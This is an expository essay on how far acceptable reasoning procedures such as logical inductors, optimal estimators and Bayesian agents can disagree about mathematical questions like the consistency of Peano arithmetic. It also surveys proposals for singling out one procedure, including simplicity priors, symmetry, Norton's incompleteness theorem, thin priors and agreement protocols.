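These results also assume that everyone consults the same oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that a program can approach some reflective oracles in the limit, which brings them slightly closer to real machines. But the paper describes the shared oracle as a critical assumption that is hard to justify. It also leaves open to what extent reflective oracles are the only solution to this problem of mutual prediction.

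There are many different reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* notes that for any way of assigning probabilities to sequences, however far from computable, some reflective oracle allows a program to compute it. An infinite list of slightly different truth-teller programs shows one way this can happen. For any infinite sequence of zeros and ones, some reflective oracle gives the first program the first digit as its stable answer, the second program the second digit, and so on, so a program that consults this oracle can read off the entire sequence. Another, equally correct oracle gives every program on the list the opposite answer.

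## How far two acceptable procedures can disagree

Two reasoners can give opposite answers to their own truth-teller sentences without either being wrong, because each sentence is about a different reasoner. A question about pi or PA is the same for everybody, so disagreement about it is harder to excuse. How much disagreement a standard allows depends heavily on the question. For example, logical inductors have to agree almost at once on some questions but can disagree forever on others.

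### Where logical inductors have to agree

Let P and Q be two logical inductors over PA. If PA proves a sentence, both inductors' prices for it tend to 1, and if PA refutes it, both tend to 0. Either way, the difference between the prices tends to 0, so P and Q meet the definition of eventual agreement.

Two acceptable procedures agree on some lists of theorems long before the proofs arrive. Timely belief makes both nearly certain of the nth theorem on an efficient list by day n, once n is large. Suppose that on day n, P gives the nth theorem a probability above 0.99 whenever n is at least 1,000, and Q does so whenever n is at least 1,000,000. Then from day 1,000,000 onwards, their probabilities for the nth theorem on day n differ by less than 0.01, even if its proof won't appear for billions of years.

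P and Q also agree by day n on lists that look random to both of them with the same frequency of truths. A list has to look random to both because the test for randomness lets a method use the reasoner's own prices. A list may pass the test for P and fail it for Q if Q's prices reveal the answers.

A weaker kind of agreement holds more widely. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the fraction of truths in an efficient list of decidable sentences converges to 0.3, the running average of an inductor's prices, taking the nth sentence on day n, must keep returning to about 0.3. But P could price every sentence at 0.3 while Q priced the true ones at 1 and the false ones at 0. Their averages would match, although their prices would differ by 0.7 on every true sentence.

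### A day fixed in advance

If you replace a logical inductor's prices for the first N days with any others, the result is still a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues call this closure under finite perturbations. The explanation is short, at least when only finitely many sentences have a price above 0 on each day, as in their algorithm.

Suppose some trader exploited the altered prices. We could then write a second trader that stores the altered prices for the first N days in a finite table. It makes no trades until day N + 1, then places the orders the first trader would place given the altered prices. From that day on, the two traders place the same orders at the same prices, so their worth differs only by what the first trader gained or lost on its trades in the first N days. Those trades involved a finite number of shares, so the difference is bounded. The second trader would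 therefore exploit the original prices, which no efficient trader can do.

For the first trillion days, one logical inductor can assign a probability of 0.999 to "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" while another assigns it 0.001. Any two logical inductors eventually agree about the digit, but there is no day by which every pair must agree. On any day fixed in advance, a logical inductor can give the claim any probability from 0 to 1, and it can even give "1+1=2" a probability of 0.

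The criterion therefore gives a person who has to answer today no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.999. In a forum discussion of logical induction, IAFF User 240 objected that its definition of exploitation captures only whether prices converge, "throwing away any rate information".

A defender can reply that no reasoner could hold every trader to the same limit. Suppose the reasoner cannot predict a hundred remote digits of pi. If she has no reason to favour any of the 10^100 possible combinations, she prices each at 1/10^100. Some trader among all possible programs already has the right combination written into it. That trader will multiply its money by 10^100, and nobody could have guarded against it in particular.

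She can still limit each trader's gains, as the algorithm does, by an amount that depends on the trader's place in a list. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the limit was $98,304. Suppose this trader watches a list of theorems and buys a full share whenever the price is below 0.9, tapering to nothing at 0.91. It waits for each share to settle before buying another. Each full purchase gains at least 10 cents, so the limit allows at most 983,040 full purchases.

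Two reasoners who kept to such limits could disagree badly about these theorems only a limited number of times, at least on days when the trader was free to buy. This standard would be stricter than logical induction, because rewriting a trillion days of prices could break the limits without violating logical induction. One weakness is that the limits depend on the order in which somebody listed the traders. Another is that they restrict how many mistakes happen but not when, so all 983,040 could still lie ahead.

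### Sentences that the axioms leave open

More time need not bring two logical inductors over PA to agree on "PA is consistent", because PA never settles the sentence. Each inductor's price for it converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1, and every fraction in that range is the limit for some logical inductor over PA.

To make the price of "PA is consistent" tend to 0.01, the proof adds one trader to the algorithm that builds a logical inductor. The algorithm has a firm that pools the orders of all the ordinary traders, and it sets each day's prices so that the firm can hardly gain.

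1. Let p be the day's price for the sentence. The new trader buys 0.01 − p shares, which means that it sells when p is above 0.01. It has no budget cap.
2. The algorithm now sets prices so that the firm and the new trader together can never be more than $1 ahead. The firm can lose at most $2 on its own. The new trader can therefore never be more than $3 ahead in any plausible world.
3. A share bought at price p gains 1 − p if PA is consistent and loses p if it isn't. Give the first outcome weight 0.01 and the second weight 0.99. The weighted average gain on a share is 0.01(1 − p) − 0.99p, which is 0.01 − p. The trader buys 0.01 − p shares, so its weighted average gain for the day is (0.01 − p)², which is never negative.
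4. Over time, its weighted average worth is the sum of these squares. Its worth is at most $3 in both outcomes, so the sum can never pass 3. A day on which the price is more than 0.1 away from 0.01 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so there are at most 300 such days. For any smaller margin there are more, but still only finitely many. The price therefore tends to 0.01.
5. The ordinary traders still cannot exploit these prices. Since the weighted average is never negative and the trader gains at most $3 if PA is inconsistent, it can lose at most 0.99 × $3 ÷ 0.01, or $297, if PA is consistent. The firm can then be at most $298 ahead. Any single trader that made unlimited gains would have carried the firm past that figure.

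The new trader can push the price toward 0.01 because it can lose $297, while the whole firm can lose only $2. With 0.99 in place of 0.01, the same steps produce an inductor whose price tends to 0.99. The two inductors can have the same axioms, stream of theorems and list of ordinary traders, and still end up 0.98 apart on whether PA is consistent. We can bring the gap as close to 1 as we like by choosing more extreme targets. The Occam bound keeps the prices of simple sentences away from 0, but it doesn't prevent this because its constant C can differ from one inductor to another.

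The full theorem shows that, for any finite list of sentences, any coherent probabilities for them, and any margin, some logical inductor has limiting prices within that margin of those probabilities. In other words, the limits of logical inductors are dense under weak convergence, which compares two assignments on finitely many sentences at a time. The proof divides the possibilities into finitely many mutually exclusive cases and has the extra trader place an order on each.

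For example, take "PA is consistent" and "PA is still consistent after we add that sentence as an axiom". The second sentence implies the first, so three possibilities remain: both hold, only the first holds, or neither does. We can assign these probabilities of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The resulting inductor is 99% sure that PA is consistent and 99% sure that PA with that axiom added is inconsistent. These beliefs are strange, but both coherence and the criterion permit them.

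The inductors that end at 0.01 and 0.99 do not disagree about anything a search could reveal, since both become almost certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols, for any computable f. The pessimistic inductor assigns high probability both to PA containing a contradiction and to nobody finding it by any deadline a program can calculate. These assignments are compatible because all of PA's theorems hold in some models that have extra "numbers" larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on, one of which codes a proof of 0=1.

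So the two reasoners would not disagree for long about a bet with a computable deadline. If the sentence is only about what PA leaves open, neither has made a mistake. If it is about the ordinary whole numbers, as most mathematicians think, the pessimist is badly wrong, and more computation will not correct her.

### What the freedom does not extend to

A companion theorem shows that logical inductors cannot approximate every coherent assignment as a whole. Closeness here means strong convergence, a stricter standard that also covers conditions involving infinitely many sentences.

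Let W be a complete extension of PA that no program can compute, even in the limit. Such a W exists because PA has more complete extensions than there are programs. One coherent assignment gives probability 1 to every sentence in W, but the limit of every logical inductor gives probability 0 to all of those sentences being true together.

To see why, suppose the limit gave W a probability of 0.001. The probability of W's first m sentences together falls towards 0.001 as m grows, so once we assume enough of them, W has more than two thirds of the remaining probability. We could then tell whether any other sentence belongs to W by checking which of the sentence and its negation has more than two thirds of the remaining probability. A program can approach the limiting probabilities, so it could approach W too, which contradicts the choice of W.

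A builder can therefore fix an inductor's opinions about a million independent sentences chosen in advance, but cannot make it nearly certain about every sentence in W at once. Another result also limits the disagreement. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, in the limit, an inductor assigns positive probability to all the axioms in an infinite set being true together, as long as a program can list them and they are consistent with the theory. The optimist and the pessimist must therefore both assign some probability to the whole infinite series "PA is consistent", "PA with that added is consistent", and so on. That probability can be tiny, and it can differ between them.

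### Reasoners of unequal strength

A designer can build a logical inductor that even traders with far more than polynomial time cannot exploit. Two inductors can then disagree on every day, even about sentences that PA settles.

The list of sentences "digit number 10ⁿ of pi is a 7" gives an example. With known methods, finding that digit takes somewhat more than 10ⁿ steps. Let P be a procedure built to withstand polynomial-time traders, and Q one built to withstand exponential-time traders. If no efficient method can predict these digits, even using P's prices, then P's price for the nth sentence on day n tends to 0.1. An exponential-time trader can compute the digit before it trades, so Q's price must approach 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 when it isn't. When the digit is a 7, the two prices therefore differ by about 0.9 for large n. Each gap closes when the deductive process reaches the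 digit, but by then there are similar gaps for later sentences.

Nobody has proved that the digits are hard to predict. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* avoids this assumption by using P's liar-type sentences. It answers Sam Eisenstat's question of whether the average of two logical inductors over the same deductive process is always a logical inductor.

For each day n, let Lₙ be true exactly when P's price for it on that day is below 0.5. P's prices for these sentences tend to 0.5, for the same reason that they tend to 0.8 when that is the threshold. Suppose Q is built to withstand any trader with time to compute P's prices for the day. Lₙ is paradoxical only for P. Such a trader can determine whether it is true by computing P's price, so Q's prices must tend to 1 on the true sentences and 0 on the false ones.

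Now average the two prices:

| | P's price | Q's price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lₙ is true | about 0.5 | about 1 | about 0.75 |
| Lₙ is false | about 0.5 | about 0 | about 0.25 |

The average of P's and Q's prices reveals whether each sentence is true. A polynomial-time trader can't compute P's prices, but it can check whether the average is near 0.75 or near 0.25. It buys a share in the first case or sells one in the second, waits for the sentence to settle, and gains about 25 cents. It can repeat this forever, so the average is not a logical inductor, although P and Q both are.

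Here, averaging the answers of two acceptable reasoners produces a reasoner who is not acceptable. This makes sense, because someone with one adviser who always knows the answer and another who always says 50% should listen to the first rather than average the two.

The example relies on a large difference in strength. One commenter on *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* asks whether averages would work if the traders betting against each inductor could also see the other's prices, and the discussion leaves that open. It does show that most mixtures of two different inductors' limiting prices are not the limiting prices of any logical inductor, provided the two limits differ. Each logical inductor is a program, so the inductors can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and so can their limits. But two different limits have a different mixture for every real number between 0 and 1, and the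 real numbers cannot be numbered this way. It remains open whether mixtures in simple proportions, such as half and half, are always limits of logical inductors.

A stronger logical inductor can be made from an ordinary one's prices. *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* shows that if we keep only the prices for days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on (day 2^(2ⁿ) for each n), we get an inductor that withstands exponential-time traders. If one of those traders could exploit the shortened series, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original by copying the other trader's trades on the days we kept and doing nothing on the days between. It would have time to do this because, once n is large enough, a polynomial-time trader has far more time on day 2^(2ⁿ) than an exponential-time trader has on day n. But no polynomial-time trader can exploit an ordinary logical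 inductor.

Much of the disagreement about remote digits is thus harmless, like the disagreement between a person's opinions now and her opinions a few years later. More time removes it, but does not remove the disagreement between the probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 for the consistency of PA.

### Two estimators with low average error

Averaging is perfectly safe under Kosoy's standard of average error. That safety is also what keeps two good estimators close together.

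Let P and Q be efficient estimators, and suppose that no efficient rival beats either of them by more than e. Let t be the true answer, 1 or 0, and let R be the average of P and Q. Multiplying out the squares shows that on every question

½(P − t)² + ½(Q − t)² − (R − t)² = ¼(P − Q)².

Now average both sides over the distribution. The first two terms become half the error of P plus half the error of Q. R is efficient too, because a program can run P and Q and take the midpoint, so R is one of the rivals. Neither P nor Q can have an error more than e above R's. The left side is therefore at most e, which gives

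E[(P − Q)²] ≤ 4e.

If e is 0.0001, the mean squared difference is at most 0.0004, and P and Q can be more than 0.1 apart on at most 4% of the questions, weighted by how likely each is to come up. The bound of 4e cannot be lowered to a smaller multiple of e. On questions that behave like fair coin tosses, where 0.5 is the best answer available, always answering 0.51 or always answering 0.49 adds 0.0001 to the mean squared error. The squared difference between those two answers is 0.0004, which is 4e.

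For Kosoy's optimal estimators, e shrinks to a negligible amount as the questions get longer, and the difference between any two estimators shrinks with it. In this sense they are unique up to an equivalence relation. This is a much better result than anything logical induction offers for a given day, but it holds only on average, and only for two people who have accepted the same distribution.

The argument also shows where the analogy with logical inductors fails. The argument requires that both estimators be compared with the same rivals and that the average of the two be one of those rivals. The inductor Q that gets P's liar-type sentences right uses more time than P's traders are allowed, so its success doesn't count against P.

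### Predictors that dominate each other

Mutual dominance, the condition for bounded disagreement, is useful even when the guaranteed fraction is tiny. Suppose P dominates Q with the constant 2⁻¹⁰⁰. P's probability for a given string of bits may then be smaller than Q's by a factor of about 10^30. But if both forecast a long sequence bit by bit, and the bits are drawn from Q, their forecasts can seldom be far apart.

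1. For every string x, Q(x)/P(x) is at most 2¹⁰⁰. The natural logarithm of this ratio is therefore at most 100 × ln 2, or 69.3, however long the string is.
2. The probability of a string is the product of the forecasts for its successive bits. The logarithm of the ratio is therefore a sum with one term for each bit, as in the bound that Kusum uses for predictors with reflective oracles.
3. Suppose Q gives the next bit a probability q of being a 1, and P gives it p. Since the bit is drawn from Q, the expected size of its term is q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that this is at least 2(q − p)². For forecasts of 0.6 and 0.5, for example, it is 0.0201, and 2(q − p)² is 0.02.
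4. The expected total of 2(q − p)² over all the bits is therefore at most 69.3, so the expected total of (q − p)² is at most 34.66.
5. Each time the forecasts differ by more than 0.1, that total grows by more than 0.01. In expectation this can happen at most 3,466 times, or about 3,470.

This figure stays the same however long the sequence runs. If Q also dominates P, the same reasoning covers data drawn from P. But the bound applies only to data that one of the two predictors describes correctly, and the truths of arithmetic don't come from a probability distribution. Like the limits on traders, the bound also allows the 3,470 disagreements to occur at any time.

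A bound like this is known for two logical inductors in one special case. Each inductor's limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure, which in turn dominates every computable source of data. Suppose the bits come from such a source and both limits dominate it with the constant 2⁻¹⁰⁰. By the steps above, each limit's squared distances from the true forecasts add up to at most 34.66 in expectation. The squared difference between two forecasts is at most twice the sum of their squared distances from a third, so the squared differences between the two inductors add up to at most 138.6 in expectation. The expected number of times they differ by more than 0.1 is therefore at most about 13,900. This bound applies to observed data and to limiting prices, which no reasoner ever finishes computing, but not to "PA is consistent".

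*Universal inductors* raises the question of whether a general bound exists and leaves it open. A universal inductor is a logical inductor without axioms. Its sentences describe the bits of an infinite string, and its prices obey the laws of probability every day, not only in the limit. The construction in *what are universal inductors again* does this by pricing all the strings up to the furthest bit any trader has mentioned and treating every later bit as a fair coin toss. As with any logical inductor without axioms, conditioning a universal inductor on PA gives a logical inductor over PA.

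It seems to be still open whether the limits of any two universal inductors dominate each other. This is equivalent to the same question about logical inductors over one theory. If the answer is yes, the constant must depend on the pair, because it cannot exceed 1/99 for the inductors that converge to 0.01 and 0.99 on the consistency of PA, and more extreme probabilities would force it lower. Even then, only the limits would be close in this sense. On a day fixed in advance, one inductor could still assign a sentence probability 0 and the other probability 1.

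The table lists the cases from the closest agreement to the loosest. In the loosest case, the two procedures share a standard only in the sense that both pass the same test.

| Question | Whose answers | How far apart they can be | Grade of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nth theorem on an efficient list, on day n | Two logical inductors | The gap shrinks to zero | Eventual agreement, usually well before the proof |
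| The nth sentence on a list that looks random to both, on day n | Two logical inductors | The gap shrinks to zero | Eventual agreement, before the answer is known |
| "PA has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) or fewer symbols", on day n | Two logical inductors | The gap shrinks to zero | Eventual agreement |
| Questions drawn from an agreed distribution | Two estimators within e of optimal | Mean squared difference of at most 4e | Agreement on average, none guaranteed on a single question |
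| The next bit of data drawn from Q | Q and a predictor that dominates it with constant 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | More than 0.1 at most about 3,470 times in expectation | Bounded disagreement, in one direction |
| The nth liar-type sentence of the weaker inductor, on day n | Two logical inductors of unequal strength | About 0.5 for every large n | Eventual agreement on each sentence, but not by day n |
| The 10^100th digit of pi is a 7, on a day fixed in advance | Two logical inductors | Anything up to 1 | Shared standard until the digit is settled |
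| PA is consistent | Two logical inductors | Anything below 1, forever | Shared standard; bounded disagreement is an open question |
| Each reasoner's own truth-teller sentence | Two logical inductors | 0 and 1 | Shared standard |

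## Arguments for singling out one procedure

Two logical inductors can keep assigning probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic forever. On any day fixed in advance, they can disagree even more about a distant digit of pi. Singling out one procedure would require a further rule for choosing among the acceptable ones, and a reason for everyone to adopt that rule.

### Preferring short programs

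Solomonoff's predictor gives more weight to data that short programs can produce. The builder of a logical inductor could likewise give a weight of 1/2^(ℓ+b) to the copy of a trader with an ℓ-bit program and a budget of b dollars. The sum of the weights is finite as long as no program is the beginning of another. A trader's weight would then no longer depend on its place in the list of traders.

But the length of a program depends on the programming language. With these weights, a copy can gain at most 3·2^(ℓ+b) dollars. In a language where the same trader needs 20 more bits, this limit is about a million times higher, so the prices can take much longer to reflect the pattern that the trader exploits.

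Any universal computer can imitate any other if it first reads a suitable translation program. The length of the shortest program for a string, called its Kolmogorov complexity, therefore changes by at most a fixed number of bits when we switch computers. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Andrei Kolmogorov, who supposed that reasonable computers would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. A difference of hundreds of bits matters much more when we assign a probability to a short sentence such as "PA is consistent". Each bit is a factor of two, so a difference of 300 bits can change the probability by a factor of about 10^90.

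Even a small change of notation can reverse an answer. Some logic textbooks take "there is" as a basic symbol and use it to define "for all", while others do the reverse. If "there is" is basic, "PA is consistent" is written as "there is *not* a number that codes a contradiction", which is one "not" longer than its negation. If "for all" is basic, it is written as "for all numbers n, n does *not* code a contradiction", and its negation is one "not" longer. Suppose "not" takes five bits and we weight the two sentences by length alone. PA then has a 3% chance of being consistent if "there is" is basic, and a 97% chance if "for all" is.

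In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), Müller looked for a way to tell natural computers from contrived ones. Suppose s is a string of bits recording a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal computer with random input prints s with a probability of about 1/2^1,000,000. A contrived computer could print s whenever the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise ignore that bit and treat the rest as the ordinary computer would. This computer is also universal, but with random input it prints s more than half the time.

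Müller thought that contrived computers are hard to imitate. The contrived computer imitates the ordinary one from then on once it reads a 1, but the ordinary computer needs about a million bits, enough to describe s, before it can imitate the contrived one.

One way to weight universal computers is by a random walk among them. The walk starts at one computer, which receives a random bit. After reading the bit, the computer treats the rest of its input as some computer would, so the walk moves to that computer and the process repeats. Only steps that lead to universal computers are allowed. If the walk spent a definite share of its time at each computer in the long run, these shares would be natural weights, and contrived computers would have small ones.

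Müller proved that no such shares exist. One can build a series of universal computers M₁, M₂, M₃, … in which each Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, Mᵢ leads back to an ordinary computer, and otherwise it becomes Mᵢ₊₁. The walk goes from M₁ to M₂ with probability 1/2, from M₂ to M₃ with 3/4, from M₃ to M₄ with 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches M₁ has at least that chance of never returning to it.

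Some smaller sets of computers do have long-run shares, but someone has to choose the set. Müller shows that no set is uniquely natural, because if one works, so does any set we get from it by systematically renaming the outputs. For example, we can describe the state of a gas by listing its particles' positions first or their velocities first, and nothing about the gas favours either order. Müller concludes that *every* attempt to remove the dependence on the computer must fail. The theorems cover only the random walk, so they don't prove this wider claim, but the example of the two logic notations supports it. *Law without law* (2017), a later work on algorithmic probability, picks an arbitrary universal computer.

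### Treating like cases alike

If nothing favours one possibility over another, it seems natural to give them equal probabilities, such as 1/10 for each possible value of an unknown digit. In *Resurrecting Logical Probability*, Franklin (2001) defends the view of John Maynard Keynes and Rudolf Carnap that such probabilities belong to logic. On this view, the probability of a hypothesis given some evidence measures how far the evidence implies it. If all we know is that Tex is a Texan and that 90% of Texans are rich, the probability that Tex is rich is 0.9, whatever anyone believes.

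The standard objection is that one can divide the possibilities in different ways. White gets a probability of 1/3 if the options for a ball's color are white, red and blue, but 1/2 if they are white and not white. Similarly, a digit of pi either is a 7 or isn't, which suggests a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/10.

Franklin replies that one can argue rationally about which division is better, and this is true for the digit. Nothing distinguishes 7 from the other digits, so a rule that gives it probability 1/2 must also give each of the others 1/2, and the ten probabilities then add up to 5. Franklin adds that people often disagree because they have different background information. For example, a person 4.99 metres tall fits the claim that everyone is under 5 metres tall, but finding one would make it almost certain that the claim is false, because we know that heights vary continuously.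 Mathematicians also weigh numerical evidence for conjectures, and nobody concludes from this that mathematics isn't objective.

The right division is much harder to find for the consistency of PA. If we use two cases, consistent and inconsistent, and weight them equally, the probability that PA is consistent is 50%. But we could also take ten sentences, starting with "PA is consistent", in which each later sentence says that PA remains consistent if we add the previous sentence as an axiom. Each sentence implies all the earlier ones, so there are eleven cases, from none of the sentences being true to all ten. PA is consistent in ten of these cases, which gives 91%. If we instead split the inconsistent case into ten, according to the last digit of the number of lines in the shortest proof of a contradiction, we get 9%.

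Franklin can still reply that such a probability has little "weight", Keynes's term for the amount of evidence behind it. A coin that has landed heads in about 500 of 1,000 throws and an untested coin that looks symmetrical both have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads next time. A few dozen throws could easily change our estimate for the untested coin, so it matters little if people start with different estimates. But if PA is consistent, no calculation in PA will settle the question, so people who start with 9% and 91% may never have to change their minds.

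Franklin also gives a betting argument for equal probabilities. You set the odds on which of three boxes contains a bean, and an opponent then chooses which box to bet on. You minimize your largest possible loss by giving each box a probability of 1/3. With ten digits instead of three boxes, the same strategy gives each digit 1/10, but if the only options are "7" and "not 7", it gives each option 1/2. The argument therefore cannot justify a particular division of the possibilities, because it assumes one.

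People who accept symmetry also disagree about what to treat symmetrically. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) compares two rules, from Williamson and Masterton, for choosing probabilities when the evidence allows a range. Both rules maximise entropy, a measure of how even a set of probabilities is. Williamson's rule chooses the most even probabilities in the range, while Masterton's averages the whole range with equal weights. If the evidence requires only that a sentence have a probability between 0.6 and 1, Williamson's rule gives 0.6 and Masterton's gives 0.8.

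### Norton's case against a complete inductive logic

Norton (2019), in *A Demonstration of the Incompleteness of Calculi of Inductive Inference*, turns the problem of dividing up possibilities into a theorem. A calculus of inductive support is complete if it determines how strongly any sentence supports any other, without relying on outside judgements. Norton argues that no useful calculus is complete, from three premises:

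- **Definability.** The strengths of support depend only on which sentences imply which.
- **Stability.** As we divide the possibilities more and more finely, each strength approaches a limit that does not depend on how we divide them.
- **Continuity.** This is a technical condition, and without it a slightly weaker version of the theorem still holds.

Stability seems reasonable in ordinary cases. For example, splitting the outcome "six" according to which side of the table the die lands on should not change the probability of a six. But two possibilities, A and B, might have exactly the same logical relations to everything else. If we then split one of them into 99 cases, it covers 99 cases out of 100, and most calculi will assign it a greater strength than the other. We cannot tell from implication alone which of these splits should make no difference. Norton proves that the strengths can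 approach stable limits only if they all approach the same limit, which makes the calculus useless.

For any question that PA settles, such as the digit of pi, definability amounts to logical omniscience, because a calculus that used every implication would give the right answer.

Definability leads to a contradiction for sentences that PA leaves open, even without the other premises. If we treat provably equivalent sentences as the same, we can swap any two sentences independent of PA, and rearrange the rest to match, without changing which sentences imply which. A probability that depended only on implication would therefore be the same for all independent sentences.

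The sentence "PA remains consistent when 'PA is consistent' is added as an axiom" implies the weaker sentence "PA is consistent". So either both hold, only the weaker one holds, or neither does. Each case is an independent sentence, so each must have the same probability, 1/3. But "PA is consistent" is also independent and holds in two of the cases, so its probability would have to be both 1/3 and 2/3.

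A limited reasoner does not satisfy definability, because her probabilities also depend on how a sentence is written and how long a calculation takes, and these can differ between sentences that PA proves equivalent. Norton's theorem therefore does not apply to a logical inductor. But this is only because a logical inductor depends on a notation, a programming language and a list of traders, which Norton would count as content from outside the calculus. He makes this point about Solomonoff's weights, which rely on the assumption that the world favours hypotheses with short descriptions.

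The reasoner could also reject stability, since she considers only finitely many sentences on any day. But she would then give up a single answer, because without stability the strength of support for a sentence can depend on which other sentences she happens to consider. Norton includes the premise to rule out this dependence.

Another response is to let people start with any probabilities they like and rely on evidence to bring them into agreement. Norton objects that, for any fixed amount of evidence, some starting probabilities are extreme enough to outweigh it. Suppose the evidence favours one hypothesis over another by a million to one. Someone who started with odds of a billion to one against the favoured hypothesis will still think it a thousand times less likely than its rival.

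### Starting from a fixed stock of facts

A prior is a set of probabilities someone holds before taking in the evidence. We could look for a prior that incorporates a fixed set of logical facts and nothing else, instead of using symmetry to find the right one. In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen calls this a thin prior and asks how to construct one.

The problem comes from a conflict between a reasoner and her later self. Suppose an accurate predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks her for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts she would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950. Once she has seen tails, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. Her earlier self would therefore like to force her later self to pay. She can avoid the conflict by choosing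 a policy using the probabilities she had before the toss and sticking to it.

The 10^100th binary digit of pi can replace the coin, with 1 counting as tails. On day 10, the best a logical inductor can do is give each value a probability of about 50%. By day 10^100, roughly speaking, its traders have computed the digit. If it is a 1, the later reasoner no longer cares what would have happened if it had been a 0, so it refuses to pay.

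She could keep using her day-10 probabilities, but they are too crude for her to predict what her policies would lead to. Thinking longer would improve them, but the traders in a logical inductor also use that time to learn new logical facts, and their trades build those facts into the prices. Once a computation has returned 0, the inductor can no longer give a sensible answer about what it would have believed if the result had been 1.

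In Benson-Tilsen's account, a thin prior has to meet several conditions:

- Computing it more precisely must not add new logical facts.
- It must know enough about the consequences of different policies to choose between them.
- It must let the reasoner benefit from the results of long computations.
- It should tell us something specific about how she will behave over time. A small set of beliefs that she computes once, and then uses to decide what to compute next, would be stable in a trivial sense but would tell us little about her later actions.

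Benson-Tilsen grants that what counts as a good thin prior may depend partly on human judgement. A commenter agrees, but thinks a solution should exist if the prior only has to be "not actively bad".

A thin prior would make one reasoner consistent over time, but it might not make two reasoners agree. Benson-Tilsen allows the prior to have some logical facts built in. Two builders could choose different facts, or different starting probabilities for everything else. Each reasoner would be stable, but the two could disagree forever about whether PA is consistent.

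### Discussing until they agree

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities and update by Bayes' theorem cannot agree to disagree. Even if they have learned different things, their current probabilities for an event must be equal if those probabilities are common knowledge, which means that both people know them, both know that both know them, and so on.

*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) shows that two reasoners who start from the same prior can nearly agree after a fairly short conversation. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. To agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, they need at most 4 × 16 = 64 messages, no matter how much each of them knows.

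The proof tracks the average square of the estimates over all situations the shared prior allows. The listener's new estimate combines the speaker's announcement with what the listener already knew. As long as the speaker's and listener's estimates differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². Since no estimate exceeds 1, the average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

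Real arguments are very different from arguments between people who share a prior. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90%. If they share a prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average.

Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. Aaronson remarks that two people who ignored their evidence and both said 1/2 would agree before exchanging any messages. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as an open question under what conditions the estimate that people agree on is approximately correct.

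*Posteriors in Limited Time* points out that results like Aumann's assume that calculations take no time. If that were true, Alice and Bob would already know the 10^100th digit of pi. Aaronson also describes how people with limited computing power could imitate the conversation. The computation required does not grow with how much they know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), an expression that equals 262,144 in the example with 64 messages. The method also assumes that they can compute the quantity under discussion for any given state of the world, which they cannot do for the digit of pi.

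Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who want to apply Bayes' theorem to a common prior but lack the computing power to do so. If they agree that their estimates pass certain easily computed consistency checks, they can agree to disagree about a question only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error. This error is the same in every state of the world, so differences in what they know about the world do not seem to explain the disagreement. But mathematical facts are also the same in every state of the world. Hanson's result therefore traces other disagreements to one that resembles a disagreement about mathematics, the kind we are trying to resolve.

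Aumann, Aaronson and Hanson all assume a common prior, but the logical inductors that end at 0.01 and 0.99 on the consistency of PA do not have one, though they may have the same axioms and theorems. If each also has the other's algorithm and enough time to run it, being given the other's probability adds no new information.

Hanson has separately argued that rational people should have a common prior. *Rationality Requires Common Priors* gives the example of someone who learns that a probe in her brain randomly changed her prior a few minutes ago. She would probably want to change it back. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* explains the general condition that a reasoner should treat how she acquired her prior as evidence.

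Suppose a programmer tossed a coin to decide whether a reasoner's probability for the consistency of Peano arithmetic (PA) would end up at 0.01 or 0.99. The toss is no evidence about PA, so it gives the reasoner no reason to keep either number. This is a good objection to letting a coin decide. But to choose a different number, the reasoner needs some probabilities it held independently of the programmer's choice, and two reasoners could differ about those as well.

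*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does without a common prior. Each day, two forecasters, such as a doctor and a computer model, take turns estimating the probability of an outcome in a new case, then learn whether it occurred. Each must be calibrated given the other's latest estimate. For example, if the doctor says 30% and the model then gives 60%, the outcome must occur on 60% of such days. Over a long enough period, on all but a fraction δ of the days, they come within ε of each other after at most 1/(δε²) rounds, and their final estimates are more accurate than their initial ones. This could work well for a series of digits that soon become known. But the guarantee for a single conversation still needs a common prior, and two people discussing whether PA is consistent might never learn the answer.

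### Pooling methods instead of opinions

Two reasoners could also combine the methods they use to form their opinions. For logical inductors, this would mean putting the traders from both into one market and computing new prices. Unlike averaging the two inductors' prices, this can produce another logical inductor.

The inductor that ends at 0.01 has a special trader that buys 0.01 − p shares of "PA is consistent" at price p, and the inductor that ends at 0.99 has one that buys 0.99 − p. If we put both traders in one inductor, they buy 1 − 2p shares in total, which is twice what a trader that buys 0.5 − p would buy, so the price tends to 0.5. But if we triple the first trader's orders, the price tends to 0.255. The two reasoners therefore have to agree on how to weight their traders before they can agree on an answer.

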